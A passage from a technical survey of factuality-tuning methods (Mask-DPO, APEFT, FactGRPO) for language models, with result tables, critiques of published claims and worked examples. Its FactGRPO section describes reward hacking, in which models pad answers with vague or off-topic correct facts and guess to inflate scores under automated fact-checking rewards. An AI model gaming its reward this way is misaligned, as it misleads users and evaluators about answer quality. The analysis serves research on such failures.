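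| 5,364 | 71.56 (1,788 topics) | 73.03 (two questions) |
| 8,046 | 77.53 | 77.53 |

With the same number of questions, covering more topics raised the score by 4.0 points and then by 1.5. There is no difference in the last row because the two training sets are identical. Scores rose in both columns as data was added, and they were still rising at the end. Some of that growth may come from longer training, since a larger dataset means more updates over the same three epochs, but this doesn't affect comparisons within a row.

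The advantage of breadth is moderate, and it applies to new topics within one dataset, where the questions are similar in kind. Even 894 topics raised the score on unseen topics by 16 points.

### The knowledge-graph hypothesis

To explain why training on one topic can improve answers about another, Gu and colleagues propose that a language model stores topics as if they were nodes in a graph, with related topics close together. On this view, a model hallucinates when its answer about one topic includes facts that belong to a nearby one. For example, if another Hungarian botanist of Varga's generation studied in Vienna, a model that stores the two close together might say that Varga studied there too.

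In their notation, φ(u) and φ(v) are the positions of topics u and v, D is the distance between them, and h(v → u) is a slip from v to u:

$$\frac{1}{D(\phi(u),\phi(v))}\;\propto\;P\big(h(u\to v)\big)\;\approx\;P\big(h(v\to u)\big)$$

Slips are more likely between close topics and about equally likely in both directions. Training the model not to mention Vienna in Varga's biography would then also help it avoid mentioning Prague in the other botanist's, even if that person never appears in the training data.

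If this is right, training topics close to the test topics should help more than distant ones. Gu and colleagues represented each topic by a vector from the model's last hidden layer, assigned every training topic to its nearest test topic, and split each cluster into a near half and a far half. They trained one model on all the near halves and another on all the far halves, then repeated the experiment with vectors from other models and with random splits. The table gives the near group's lead in points under ANAH-v2 or, for random splits, the difference between the two groups.

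| Source of the topic vectors | Training Llama 3.1 8B | Training InternLM2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 4.49 | 2.43 |
| The other of these two models | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's embedding model | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Random split | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Closeness mattered most when the vectors came from the model being trained, which supports the idea that each model has its own arrangement of topics. For Llama, the effect was much larger than the difference between random halves, though each model had only one random split. Sorting by the vectors of whole questions instead of topics gave a lead of only 0.23 points.

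But distance explains only a small part of the improvement on unseen topics. Llama scored 68.94% after training on the far half, almost 20 points above the untrained model, and the near half added another 4.5 points. A simpler explanation for the rest is that the model learned general habits, such as leaving out details it is unsure of. Those habits would carry over to any topic and would also explain the shorter biographies.

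Gu and colleagues also measured entity vectors in 200 training pairs. After training, the vectors of entities in the preferred answers had moved closer to their topic's vector, by 1.97 on average, while those in the rejected answers had moved away by 4.09. The model had trained on these answers, so this doesn't show that the effect spreads to other topics.

*Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025) offers indirect support. It examined five knowledge graphs, which are databases that link entities by their relations. Models' levels of knowledge about two entities were more similar when the entities were neighbours than when they were chosen at random. This is consistent with a graph-like structure, but it could also arise if well-known entities tend to be linked to each other. It doesn't show that training on one entity improves answers about its neighbours.

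### Did training change what the model knows?

The hypothesis also implies that training changes the model's stored knowledge instead of just making correct answers more likely. To test this, Gu and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest. If the untrained model can already produce equally good answers, only less often, the gap between it and the trained model should close as the number of samples grows.

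| Answers sampled | Untrained | Mask-DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | 70.7 | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.4 | 89.8 | 16.4 |
| 32 | 76.3 | 90.5 | 14.2 |
| 64 | 76.9 | 92.8 | 15.9 |
| 128 | 79.4 | 93.5 | 14.1 |
| 256 | 81.0 | 94.1 | 13.1 |

A gap of 13 points remained at 256 samples, whereas in earlier experiments on mathematical reasoning the trained and untrained models converged. Gu and colleagues conclude from this contrast that factuality training changes the structure of the model's knowledge. The gap still shrank by over 40%, although some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%.

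The conclusion also depends heavily on ANAH-v2, which labelled the training data, selected the best answers and graded them. Choosing the highest of 256 scores favours answers that ANAH-v2 has scored too high. Suppose it has a 10% chance of marking each false sentence as true, independently, and never marks a true one as false. An answer with two false sentences has a 1% chance of a perfect score, but among 256 such answers, the chance of at least one perfect score is 92%. If training has also taught the model to write the kinds of sentence that ANAH-v2 marks as true, including filler, that advantage will persist however many answers one samples.

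*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment with the opposite result. Three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were trained with GRPO on short factual questions that had known answers. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, even though the training and test questions shared no facts. After training, one or two samples often did as well as 16 or 32 had before. But with 256 samples the gap closed, and the untrained models could usually produce the facts that training had seemed to add, so training had mostly made stored answers easier to retrieve.

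Yang and colleagues also used one judge for both training and testing, but they checked it against human raters on 200 outputs. The judge agreed with the raters 92% of the time overall, more often after training than before, and accepted no answer that they had rejected. Still, their experiment differs from Mask-DPO in training method and answer length. DPO on a fixed set of pairs barely helped in their setting, raising Llama's score on Natural Questions to only 30.5%. One possible reason DPO helped much more in Gu and colleagues' tests is that a model writing a long answer can choose which facts to include, a choice that a short question doesn't allow.

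Even if the gap remained under a perfect judge, it would not prove that the model had gained knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, from three models. They trained a simple classifier to recognize correct answers from each model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A model can therefore encode a fact that does not appear in 256 samples, and training that only made the fact easier to produce would look like new knowledge in Gu and colleagues' test.

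## Preference pairs about single facts, and transfer to new tasks (APEFT)

FactAlign (Huang and Chen) also improved answers on unseen topics, and Mask-DPO (Gu and colleagues) made biographies more accurate, but in both tests the task was still to write an informative answer about one subject. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a larger distribution shift in *Beyond Under-Alignment*. They trained models only on biographies of famous people, then tested them on new biographies and on open-ended topics, questions with false premises and short factual questions.

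### Five losses and four tests

Yuan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and took people's names from a YouGov popularity list. As in FactTune's reference-based version, they had each model write several biographies of each person and used FActScore to rank the biographies into pairs. This gave 2,730 pairs for Llama 2 and 2,777 for Llama 3.

The researchers trained each model on its own pairs with five losses. Let m be the preferred answer's log ratio minus the rejected answer's.

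| Loss | Effect on a pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | Keeps increasing m, but more and more weakly |
| RSO (simplified) | Increases m with constant force, then stops at a fixed lead |
| IPO | Moves m toward a fixed target, and back down if it overshoots |
| KTO (paired version) | Compares each answer's log ratio with a reference point |
| CPO | Works like DPO without a reference model, and also imitates the preferred answer |

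The four test sets differ greatly in size:

| Test | Prompts | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44 | Write a short biography of Robert Duvall | Factual precision |
| FAVA (open-ended topics) | 100 | Explain the company Hypermarcas | Factual precision |
| FPQA (false premises) | 986 | Why did Einstein win the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics? | Accuracy |
| KUQA (short questions) | 946 | What languages did Mila Kunis speak as a child? | Accuracy |

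Einstein's prize was for 1921, so a good answer to the FPQA example has to correct the question. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) built such questions by collecting facts that a model could state when asked directly, changing one detail in each, and putting the altered fact into a question. Llama 2 13B answered only 24.3% of 4,004 such questions correctly, although the researchers had kept only facts that it knew. The questions therefore test whether a model uses what it knows when the prompt contradicts that knowledge.

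### Results after training on biographies

The table gives the results for Llama 3, in percent.

| Test | Untuned | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO | RSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 86.4 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 86.2 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| FAVA | 69.1 | 72.3 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 70.9 |
| False premises | 82.9 | 56.0 | 85.8 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 47.3 |
| Short questions | 74.3 | 70.2 | 56.2 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
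| Average | 78.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 69.7 |

Across both models, precision on biographies rose in eight of the ten training runs, by up to 7 points. FAVA scores rose in nine, by up to 4 points. Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten, by 0.3 to 18 points.

The false-premise results depended on the model. Llama 3's score fell by 17 to 36 points with every loss function except IPO, while Llama 2's rose by 11 to 21 points with every loss function. Yuan and colleagues' summary, that performance on new tasks "either increases minimally or decreases", leaves out those gains. It also understates the drops, because the largest drop they report, 8.47%, is RSO's drop in Llama 3's four-task average, which includes biographies, where the score rose.

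The long-form tests are small, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. If the change in precision varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change over 100 FAVA prompts has a standard error of 2 points. The two question sets are large enough that chance doesn't explain Llama 3's biggest drops.

A model can write more accurate biographies and yet answer fewer questions about famous people, because only a biography lets it choose its facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared short- and long-form answers to the same factual questions. When a question's two answers matched in correctness, both were usually wrong.

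### Under-alignment and over-alignment

Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations for the poor transfer. Under-alignment means that training barely changes the model's behaviour on new tasks. For example, the tuned model might answer a question about Einstein's contributions almost exactly as it did before. Over-alignment means that training does change the behaviour, but because of features of the training data unrelated to factuality. For example, the model might learn from biographies that vague praise is hard to mark as false, and then reply that Einstein's "insights are unparalleled".

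Giving the model a stronger or clearer signal about facts may help with under-alignment, but a stronger signal could make over-alignment worse. For over-alignment, the remedy may instead be to remove the misleading features from the training data.

#### The token-rank test

To choose between the two explanations, Yuan and colleagues adapted a test from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*:

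1. The tuned model writes an answer.
2. At each position, the untuned model receives the prompt and the tuned model's text so far, and ranks all possible next tokens by probability.
3. The test compares the rank of the token that the tuned model wrote under the two models.

$$\delta_t = \text{rank}_{\text{untuned}}(t) - \text{rank}_{\text{tuned}}(t)$$

Yuan and colleagues count a token as shifted if δ is greater than zero. Suppose the tuned model writes that Ilona Varga took her doctorate in "Prague", its top-ranked token, while the untuned model ranks "Vienna" first and "Prague" second. Then δ is 1, so "Prague" is shifted. Under the original, stricter test, a token is shifted only if the untuned model ranks it below third.

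Lin, Ravichander and colleagues used the test to study how assistant training changes a pre-trained model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, 77.7% of tokens were also the pre-trained model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", not factual content.

Yuan and colleagues ran their version on Llama 2 with all five losses. They found that shifted tokens were almost three times as frequent in biographies as in answers to FAVA prompts, so they concluded that under-alignment was the main cause of the poor transfer.

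#### Can the test explain the falling scores?

Under-alignment is a reasonable explanation for the results on FAVA, where scores rose a little and the text changed less than in biographies. But it can't explain a large drop, because a model whose behaviour hardly changes should get nearly the same score. Llama 3's accuracy on false premises fell from 82.9% to 47.3% after training with RSO, so its answers to at least about 350 of the 986 questions must have changed from right to wrong.

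The researchers report the test only for Llama 2, on biographies and FAVA. They did not apply it to short questions, where both models got worse, or to Llama 3's answers to false-premise questions. The evidence for under-alignment therefore comes from a task on which Llama 2's scores improved with every loss function.

A few shifted tokens can also have a large effect. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They let the original model write solutions but replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's choices. Replacing 3.9% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. Replacing 5% of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices erased the gain. Factual answers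 may be even more sensitive, because one wrong name or year makes a short answer false.

We also can't tell from the count why a token changed. A model that learned to write vague praise might have as many shifted tokens as one that learned to correct its errors. To separate over-alignment from useful learning, we would have to read the changed tokens on the tasks where scores fell. If Llama 3 used to begin by correcting a question's false premise and now begins by answering the question, that would suggest over-alignment. Such a habit is plausible because every training prompt was a request for a biography and none contained a false premise. But the same kind of training made Llama 2 better at these questions, so the habit can't be the whole explanation.

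### Turning true-or-false verdicts into pairs

Yuan and colleagues suspected that the coarse signal from whole biographies caused the under-alignment. Their method, Atomic Preference Enhanced Factuality Tuning (APEFT), adds pairs that each concern a single fact:

1. ChatGPT extracts atomic claims from both biographies in each existing pair.
2. The model being trained judges each claim as true or false many times, sampling at a temperature of 1.
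3. If r is the share of correct verdicts, the claim counts as known when r = 1, unknown when r = 0, and potentially known when r is in between.
4. Each potentially known claim yields an atomic pair. The true-or-false question is the prompt, a correct verdict is the preferred answer, and an incorrect verdict is the rejected one.

Here is how this might work for three claims from a biography of Varga, with ten invented verdicts per claim:

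| Claim | Actually | Model's verdicts | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varga was a botanist | True | True 10 | 1.0 | Known, no pair |
| Varga took her doctorate in Vienna | False | False 6, True 4 | 0.6 | Potentially known, one pair |
| Varga won the Kossuth Prize | False | True 10 | 0.0 | Unknown, no pair |

For the second claim, the prompt is a true-or-false question about whether Varga took her doctorate in Vienna. The preferred response is "False" and the rejected response is "True".

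If each verdict is one token, DPO makes "False" more likely and "True" less likely without affecting any other text, which avoids the credit-assignment problem of a whole biography. But the model learns to judge a claim, not to write one. Prague does not appear in the pair, so any improvement in the biography has to come from transfer between the two tasks.

APEFT also skips the claim about the prize, on which the model is consistently wrong. This avoids training on an unfamiliar fact, but APEFT therefore does not directly address self-consistent errors.

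Zhang and colleagues asked similar true-or-false questions in Self-Alignment for Factuality, but they used the verdicts to rank whole biographies, whereas APEFT trains on the verdicts themselves. Yuan and colleagues made 2,063 atomic pairs for each model and mixed them with the biography pairs, which enlarged the training sets by about three quarters.

### Results by task

As a control, the researchers replaced the atomic pairs with pairs built from questions in the TriviaQA dataset about the same famous people, which the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The table gives averages over the five losses, calculated from the published scores.

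| Model and test | Untuned | Biography pairs only | With atomic pairs | With trivia pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, biographies | 82.1 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama 2, FAVA | 60.4 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 63.4 |
| Llama 2, false premises | 23.0 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| Llama 2, short questions | 68.1 | 64.6 | 68.2 | 71.8 |
| **Llama 2, average** | **58.4** | **62.8** | **64.2** | **61.3** |
| Llama 3, biographies | 86.4 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 88.7 |
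| Llama 3, FAVA | 69.1 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3, false premises | 82.9 | 63.0 | 84.7 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3, short questions | 74.3 | 67.7 | 76.6 | 80.2 |
| **Llama 3, average** | **78.2** | **72.4** | **79.2** | **73.1** |

Atomic pairs raised the four-task average for both models and all five losses. The mean gain in the table is about 4.1 points, somewhat more than the 3.45% in the abstract. For Llama 3, however, much of this gain only reversed the drop caused by the biography pairs. With DPO, the average rose from 72.62 to 76.19, still below the untuned model's 78.18. RSO also stayed below the untuned model, while IPO, KTO and CPO ended above it, with CPO highest at 81.91.

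On long-form answers, Llama 2 improved on biographies and FAVA with every loss, by up to 3.6 points. Llama 3 got worse with every loss, except with IPO on biographies. With DPO, its precision fell from 91.9% to 90.7% on biographies and from 72.3% to 69.5% on FAVA. The average number of correct facts per FAVA answer also fell, from 29.2 to 25.4, while the number of errors hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues say that atomic pairs can make long answers more accurate, citing Llama 2 on FAVA as an example, but the Llama 3 results don't support this.

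Most of Llama 3's gain came from false-premise questions, where accuracy rose by 10 to 32 points depending on the loss. This makes sense because judging whether a claim is true is similar to noticing that a question contains a false claim. Results on short questions also improved, by 3 to 16 points.

Trivia pairs helped more than atomic pairs on short questions, which they closely resemble, but they lowered accuracy on false premises for both models. Atomic pairs have the higher four-task average mainly because of the false-premise test. On the other three tests, Llama 3 averages 77.3 with atomic pairs and 79.2 with trivia pairs, and Llama 2 averages 73.7 and 74.1, respectively.

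Yuan and colleagues take the comparison as evidence for selecting facts from the training biographies. But the two sets of pairs also differ in format, since the biography pairs use true-or-false verdicts and the trivia pairs use answers to questions. A fairer control would use true-or-false verdicts for the trivia facts too. The simplest reading is that each kind of pair helped most on the test that most resembled it.

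The published table also appears to contain two copying errors. Llama 3's biography results with IPO and trivia pairs are identical to Llama 2's, including the number of facts per answer, and two of Llama 3's FAVA results are identical to each other. Each affects only one of the five values used to calculate an average above. Independent evidence would be more useful, but Amatya and colleagues did not include APEFT among the five methods they reproduced.

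### More pairs and wider score gaps

Yuan and colleagues tested on Llama 2 whether more biography pairs, or pairs with a clearer winner, would work as well as atomic pairs. As they added biography pairs, precision on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off, and accuracy on short questions fell sharply. Gu and colleagues found that Mask-DPO's scores kept rising with more data, but they added new questions, often on new topics, and tested the model on the same kind of question.

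For the second test, the researchers sorted pairs by the difference in factual precision between the two biographies: up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, and above 0.2. They trained on equal numbers from each group and on a mixture. With DPO, training on the middle group gave the best results on the new tasks.

Pairs with the narrowest gaps do poorly because evaluator errors reverse the order of close pairs most often. It is less clear why the widest gaps do worse than the middle ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the score measures agreement with Wikipedia rather than with what the model knows, so a wider gap need not mean a more useful pair. Biographies with very different precision may also differ in other ways, such as length, and the model could learn those differences instead.

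Studies of general preference data agree that very narrow gaps are a poor choice but disagree about wide ones:

- He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, scored answers from 0 to 9 and got the best results from pairs with a gap of 2 or 3, especially when both answers scored highly.
- *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt. The best pairs usually combined an answer two standard deviations above the average reward with one two standard deviations below it.
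- *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs. Gaps of at least 3 points beat smaller gaps, which its authors attribute partly to less noise in the labels.

These studies measured instruction following and general quality on scales that can't be compared with differences in factual precision. The best gap for factuality probably depends on how noisy the evaluator is and how much the model's answers vary.

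### Preference tuning under domain shift

Poor transfer also occurs outside factuality training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that reward models trained on labels from a weaker model can do well on familiar data but fail on other preference datasets. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the broadest comparison of training methods. It tests whether the choice of loss affects transfer, but it doesn't measure factuality.

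Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on one domain and tested them on another. They studied three shifts, from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusing help with cybercrime to refusing help with violence. They compared supervised fine-tuning with five preference methods: DPO, KTO, PPO, GRPO and ORPO, which combines fine-tuning and preference training in one stage.

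The table shows part of the summarization results for Llama. Each score is the percentage of cases in which GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. All training data came from Reddit.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
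| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

DPO's gap was more than eight times GRPO's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training on fixed pairs over-specializes a model, while GRPO's continual sampling of new answers prevents this. But the two methods scored almost the same on news articles, the new domain, and GRPO's gap was smaller because it improved much less on Reddit posts. The pattern reversed with OLMo, where DPO's gap was within a point of zero and GRPO's was 8.3 points.

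The choice of data affected the score more than the choice of loss. In one condition, a larger model wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers marked these as preferred over the original human summaries. After fine-tuning and DPO on these pairs, Llama scored 78.5% on news articles. The score was 62.9% when the larger model summarized Reddit posts instead, so most of the benefit came from training on the target domain and not from the quality of the larger model's writing. Training on a tenth of the news pairs was enough to reach 77.1%.

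Models trained this way wrote less varied summaries. About 10% of their summaries followed the same template, beginning "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human ones. Applying the finding to factuality carries a further risk, because a larger model's answers may contain facts unfamiliar to the model being trained. It would be safer to sample the model's own answers to a wider range of prompts, including short questions and false premises, and have an evaluator label them.

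## Live claim checking as a reward for reasoning models (FactGRPO)

DPO and KTO train on answers that developers collected and labelled beforehand. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) instead ran the evaluator during training, so the policy got a score for each answer soon after writing it. Amatya and colleagues later named this method FactGRPO. It trains a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before its final answer.

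### Factual errors in reasoning models

The researchers, most of them at Meta, first compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same developers. The table gives VeriScore averages over six sets of long-form prompts.

| Model | Type | Factual precision | Detail level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Ordinary | 51.4% | 21.9 |
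| QwQ 32B | Reasoning | 38.3% | 27.3 |

The share of unsupported claims, which Chen and colleagues call the hallucination rate, was 10 points higher for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points higher for QwQ than for their counterparts. QwQ also gave more supported claims than its counterpart, while DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning for reasoning models concentrates on mathematics and code and neglects facts. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng also found that this training increases hallucination, which they attribute to noisy gradients, randomness in the model's outputs and a tendency to settle on poor solutions.

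Longer reasoning does not seem to cause hallucination by itself. *PhantomBench* (2026) again found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on TriviaQA questions with thinking on and off, and found that thinking corrected some wrong answers but also made some right answers wrong. In OpenAI's chart from August 2025, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking had a lower error rate than the non-reasoning GPT-4o. A reward for factual accuracy might therefore teach a model to reason about facts more reliably.

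Chen and colleagues gave that reward during training because online reinforcement learning had produced much of the recent progress in reasoning models, and because earlier factuality research had found that models learn best from their own current answers. They kept DPO as a baseline.

### A DPO baseline with a length limit

Both methods needed fact-seeking prompts. Chen and colleagues tried to select them from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, but the language model they used for sorting made too many mistakes. Instead, they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, using prompts from WildChat and the non-test part of LongFact as examples. The new questions cover topics such as how saltwater barriers protect coastal aquifers and how credit card interest works.

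The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had it write ten answers with reasoning for each of 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the highest-precision answer to each question. Without this step, the model did not learn from DPO to keep its reasoning and answer in the required format.

The other 4,000 questions served for DPO and GRPO. For DPO, the model again wrote ten answers to each question, which makes 45 possible pairs. A pair qualifies if

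$$P_w - P_l > 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|1-\frac{\ell_w}{\ell_l}\right| \le 0.1$$

where P is an answer's factual precision, ℓ is its length, and w and l stand for the preferred and the rejected answer. Among the qualifying pairs, the one with the largest gap in precision enters the training set. If no pair qualifies, the question is dropped. About 3,700 pairs remained.

Suppose the ten answers to a question about Ilona Varga include these four:

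| Biography | Precision | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 90 |
| B | 0.80 | 290 |
| C | 0.60 | 300 |
| D | 0.45 | 310 |

A and D have the largest gap, but A is 71% shorter. DPO on many such pairs could simply teach the model to write less. This is a real risk because leaving out false statements shortens an answer, so the more precise answer in a pair is usually the shorter one. The length limit rules out every pair that includes A, which leaves B and D as the pair. Their gap is 0.35, and their lengths differ by about 6%.

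The limit applies only to length, so B could fill its 290 words with safe generalities and still win. The results suggest something like this happened. DPO raised average precision from 45.0% to 67.8% and slightly increased the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons.

### How a policy can exploit simpler rewards

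Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision alone favours short answers. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims removes that incentive but encourages irrelevant claims, because the evaluator checks whether a claim has support, not whether it answers the question. A model could get an excellent score by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every prompt.

Chen and colleagues saw a milder version in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but only its first sentence was about Wildes.

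### The full reward

FactGRPO's reward has a term for each of precision, detail and relevance:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\[4pt] \dfrac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\,\log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

- S and T are again the numbers of supported and total claims. They cover only the final answer, not the reasoning.
- The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if a judge considers the answer y better than a reference answer y_ref, and 0 if not. The untrained Llama model does both jobs: it writes its own answer to the question, then compares the two.
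- λ and μ are the weights for detail and relevance.

The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. As Amatya and colleagues point out, it also rewards detail even when λ is zero. A single supported claim scores 0.50, while twenty supported claims out of twenty score 0.95. Adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected score from S/(T + 1) to (S + p)/(T + 2), which is higher whenever p exceeds S/(T + 1). A claim as reliable as the rest of the answer therefore always raises the expected score.

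The table applies the reward, using natural logarithms, to three invented answers about Varga. One answer makes a single claim, which is supported, and a detailed answer has 16 supported claims out of 20. An off-topic answer has 18 out of 20, nearly all about botany in general. Only the detailed answer beats the reference.

| Weights | One claim | Detailed | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0.500 | 0.762 | 0.857 |
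| λ = 0.01, μ = 0 | 0.507 | 0.790 | 0.887 |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.862 | 0.857 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.890 | 0.887 |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 0.569 | 1.145 | 1.152 |

Without the relevance term, the off-topic answer gets the highest reward. A relevance weight of 0.1 is just enough to put the detailed answer ahead, and a large weight on detail puts the off-topic answer back in front. The relevance term gives limited protection because beating the reference adds only as much reward as ten points of smoothed precision. If all 20 claims in the off-topic answer had support, it would get the highest reward under every set of weights in the table.

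During training, the policy wrote four answers to each question. Chen and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation.

### Checking an answer in under five seconds

One pass through 4,000 questions with four answers each produces about 16,000 answers. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking them one at a time would take 22 days. Chen and colleagues reduced the time to less than five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total.

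The original VeriScore spends most of its time waiting because it processes sentences one at a time. The new version sends all the sentences to the language model in one batch for claim extraction, runs the Google searches in parallel, and then verifies all the claims in another batch. It splits the work across eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B.

This speeds up checking, but the eight copies occupied 32 H100 GPUs, nearly as many as the 40 that trained the policy and generated its answers. *VeriFastScore* reduces the computation needed for checking by using a model trained for the task, and runs 6.6 times faster than VeriScore.

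### Results on six benchmarks

The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. Each cell below gives precision in percent, then the detail level. For trained models, a third number gives the win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning + DPO | Fine-tuning + GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
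| LongFact | 60.0 / 36.8 | 75.1 / 26.2 / 55.7 | 79.7 / 32.4 / 47.2 | 79.4 / 37.2 / 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 / 30.7 | 62.1 / 18.5 / 49.0 | 70.5 / 26.6 / 33.7 | 70.3 / 30.8 / 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 / 30.7 | 70.1 / 22.9 / 43.1 | 79.2 / 33.9 / 32.5 | 79.7 / 36.9 / 50.4 |
| Biographies | 25.9 / 10.3 | 36.5 / 8.9 / 56.5 | 46.6 / 12.1 / 48.3 | 47.1 / 14.8 / 59.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 / 7.8 | 26.6 / 7.1 / 54.9 | 50.9 / 16.4 / 30.1 | 54.8 / 20.2 / 47.1 |
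| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 / 28.3 | 65.1 / 21.3 / 47.0 | 79.7 / 33.0 / 35.0 | 77.1 / 34.3 / 52.8 |
| **Published average** | **45.0 / 23.5** | **55.9 / 17.5 / 51.0** | **67.8 / 25.7 / 37.8** | **68.1 / 29.0 / 54.4** |

FactBench-Hard draws on real chatbot conversations, and Factory-Hard consists of difficult prompts that people have checked. On average, GRPO raised precision by 23.1 points and the detail level by 23%. The 23% may be slightly too high, because the untrained model's six detail levels average 24.1, not the published 23.5. With 24.1 as the baseline, the increase would be about 20%.

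The extra detail is also unevenly spread across benchmarks. The number of supported claims barely rose on LongFact and FAVA but more than doubled on Factory-Hard, which accounts for about two fifths of the total increase. Factory-Hard is also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not, so many of the added facts there were probably of little use to the person asking.

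GRPO and DPO reached almost the same precision, so GRPO's advantage lies in detail and win rate. But the two runs differ in more than their training method, because precision alone ranked the DPO pairs, while the GRPO reward included relevance. A fairer comparison is with GRPO trained on the precision term alone, which appears in the ablations:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
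|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision + relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With the precision term alone, GRPO still beat DPO on all three measures, but its win rate was only 5.7 points higher. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by another 10.9 points, so about two thirds of GRPO's lead in win rate came from the change in reward and the rest from live training.

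Of the two problems Chen and colleagues warn about, short answers and irrelevant facts, only the second appeared in these results. Rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps because the smoothed formula already favours longer answers. Rewarding precision and detail together gave the best precision of any run, so a developer relying only on VeriScore would have chosen this model. But it also had the lowest win rate, and on closer reading its answers contained more general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question.

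A detail weight of 0.1 brought the problem back even with the relevance term in place. It also encourages guessing. For an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20, another claim raises the precision term only if its chance of support is above 76%. The detail term lowers that threshold to 68%. The lower threshold is consistent with the rise in unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0.

### What the reasoning contributes

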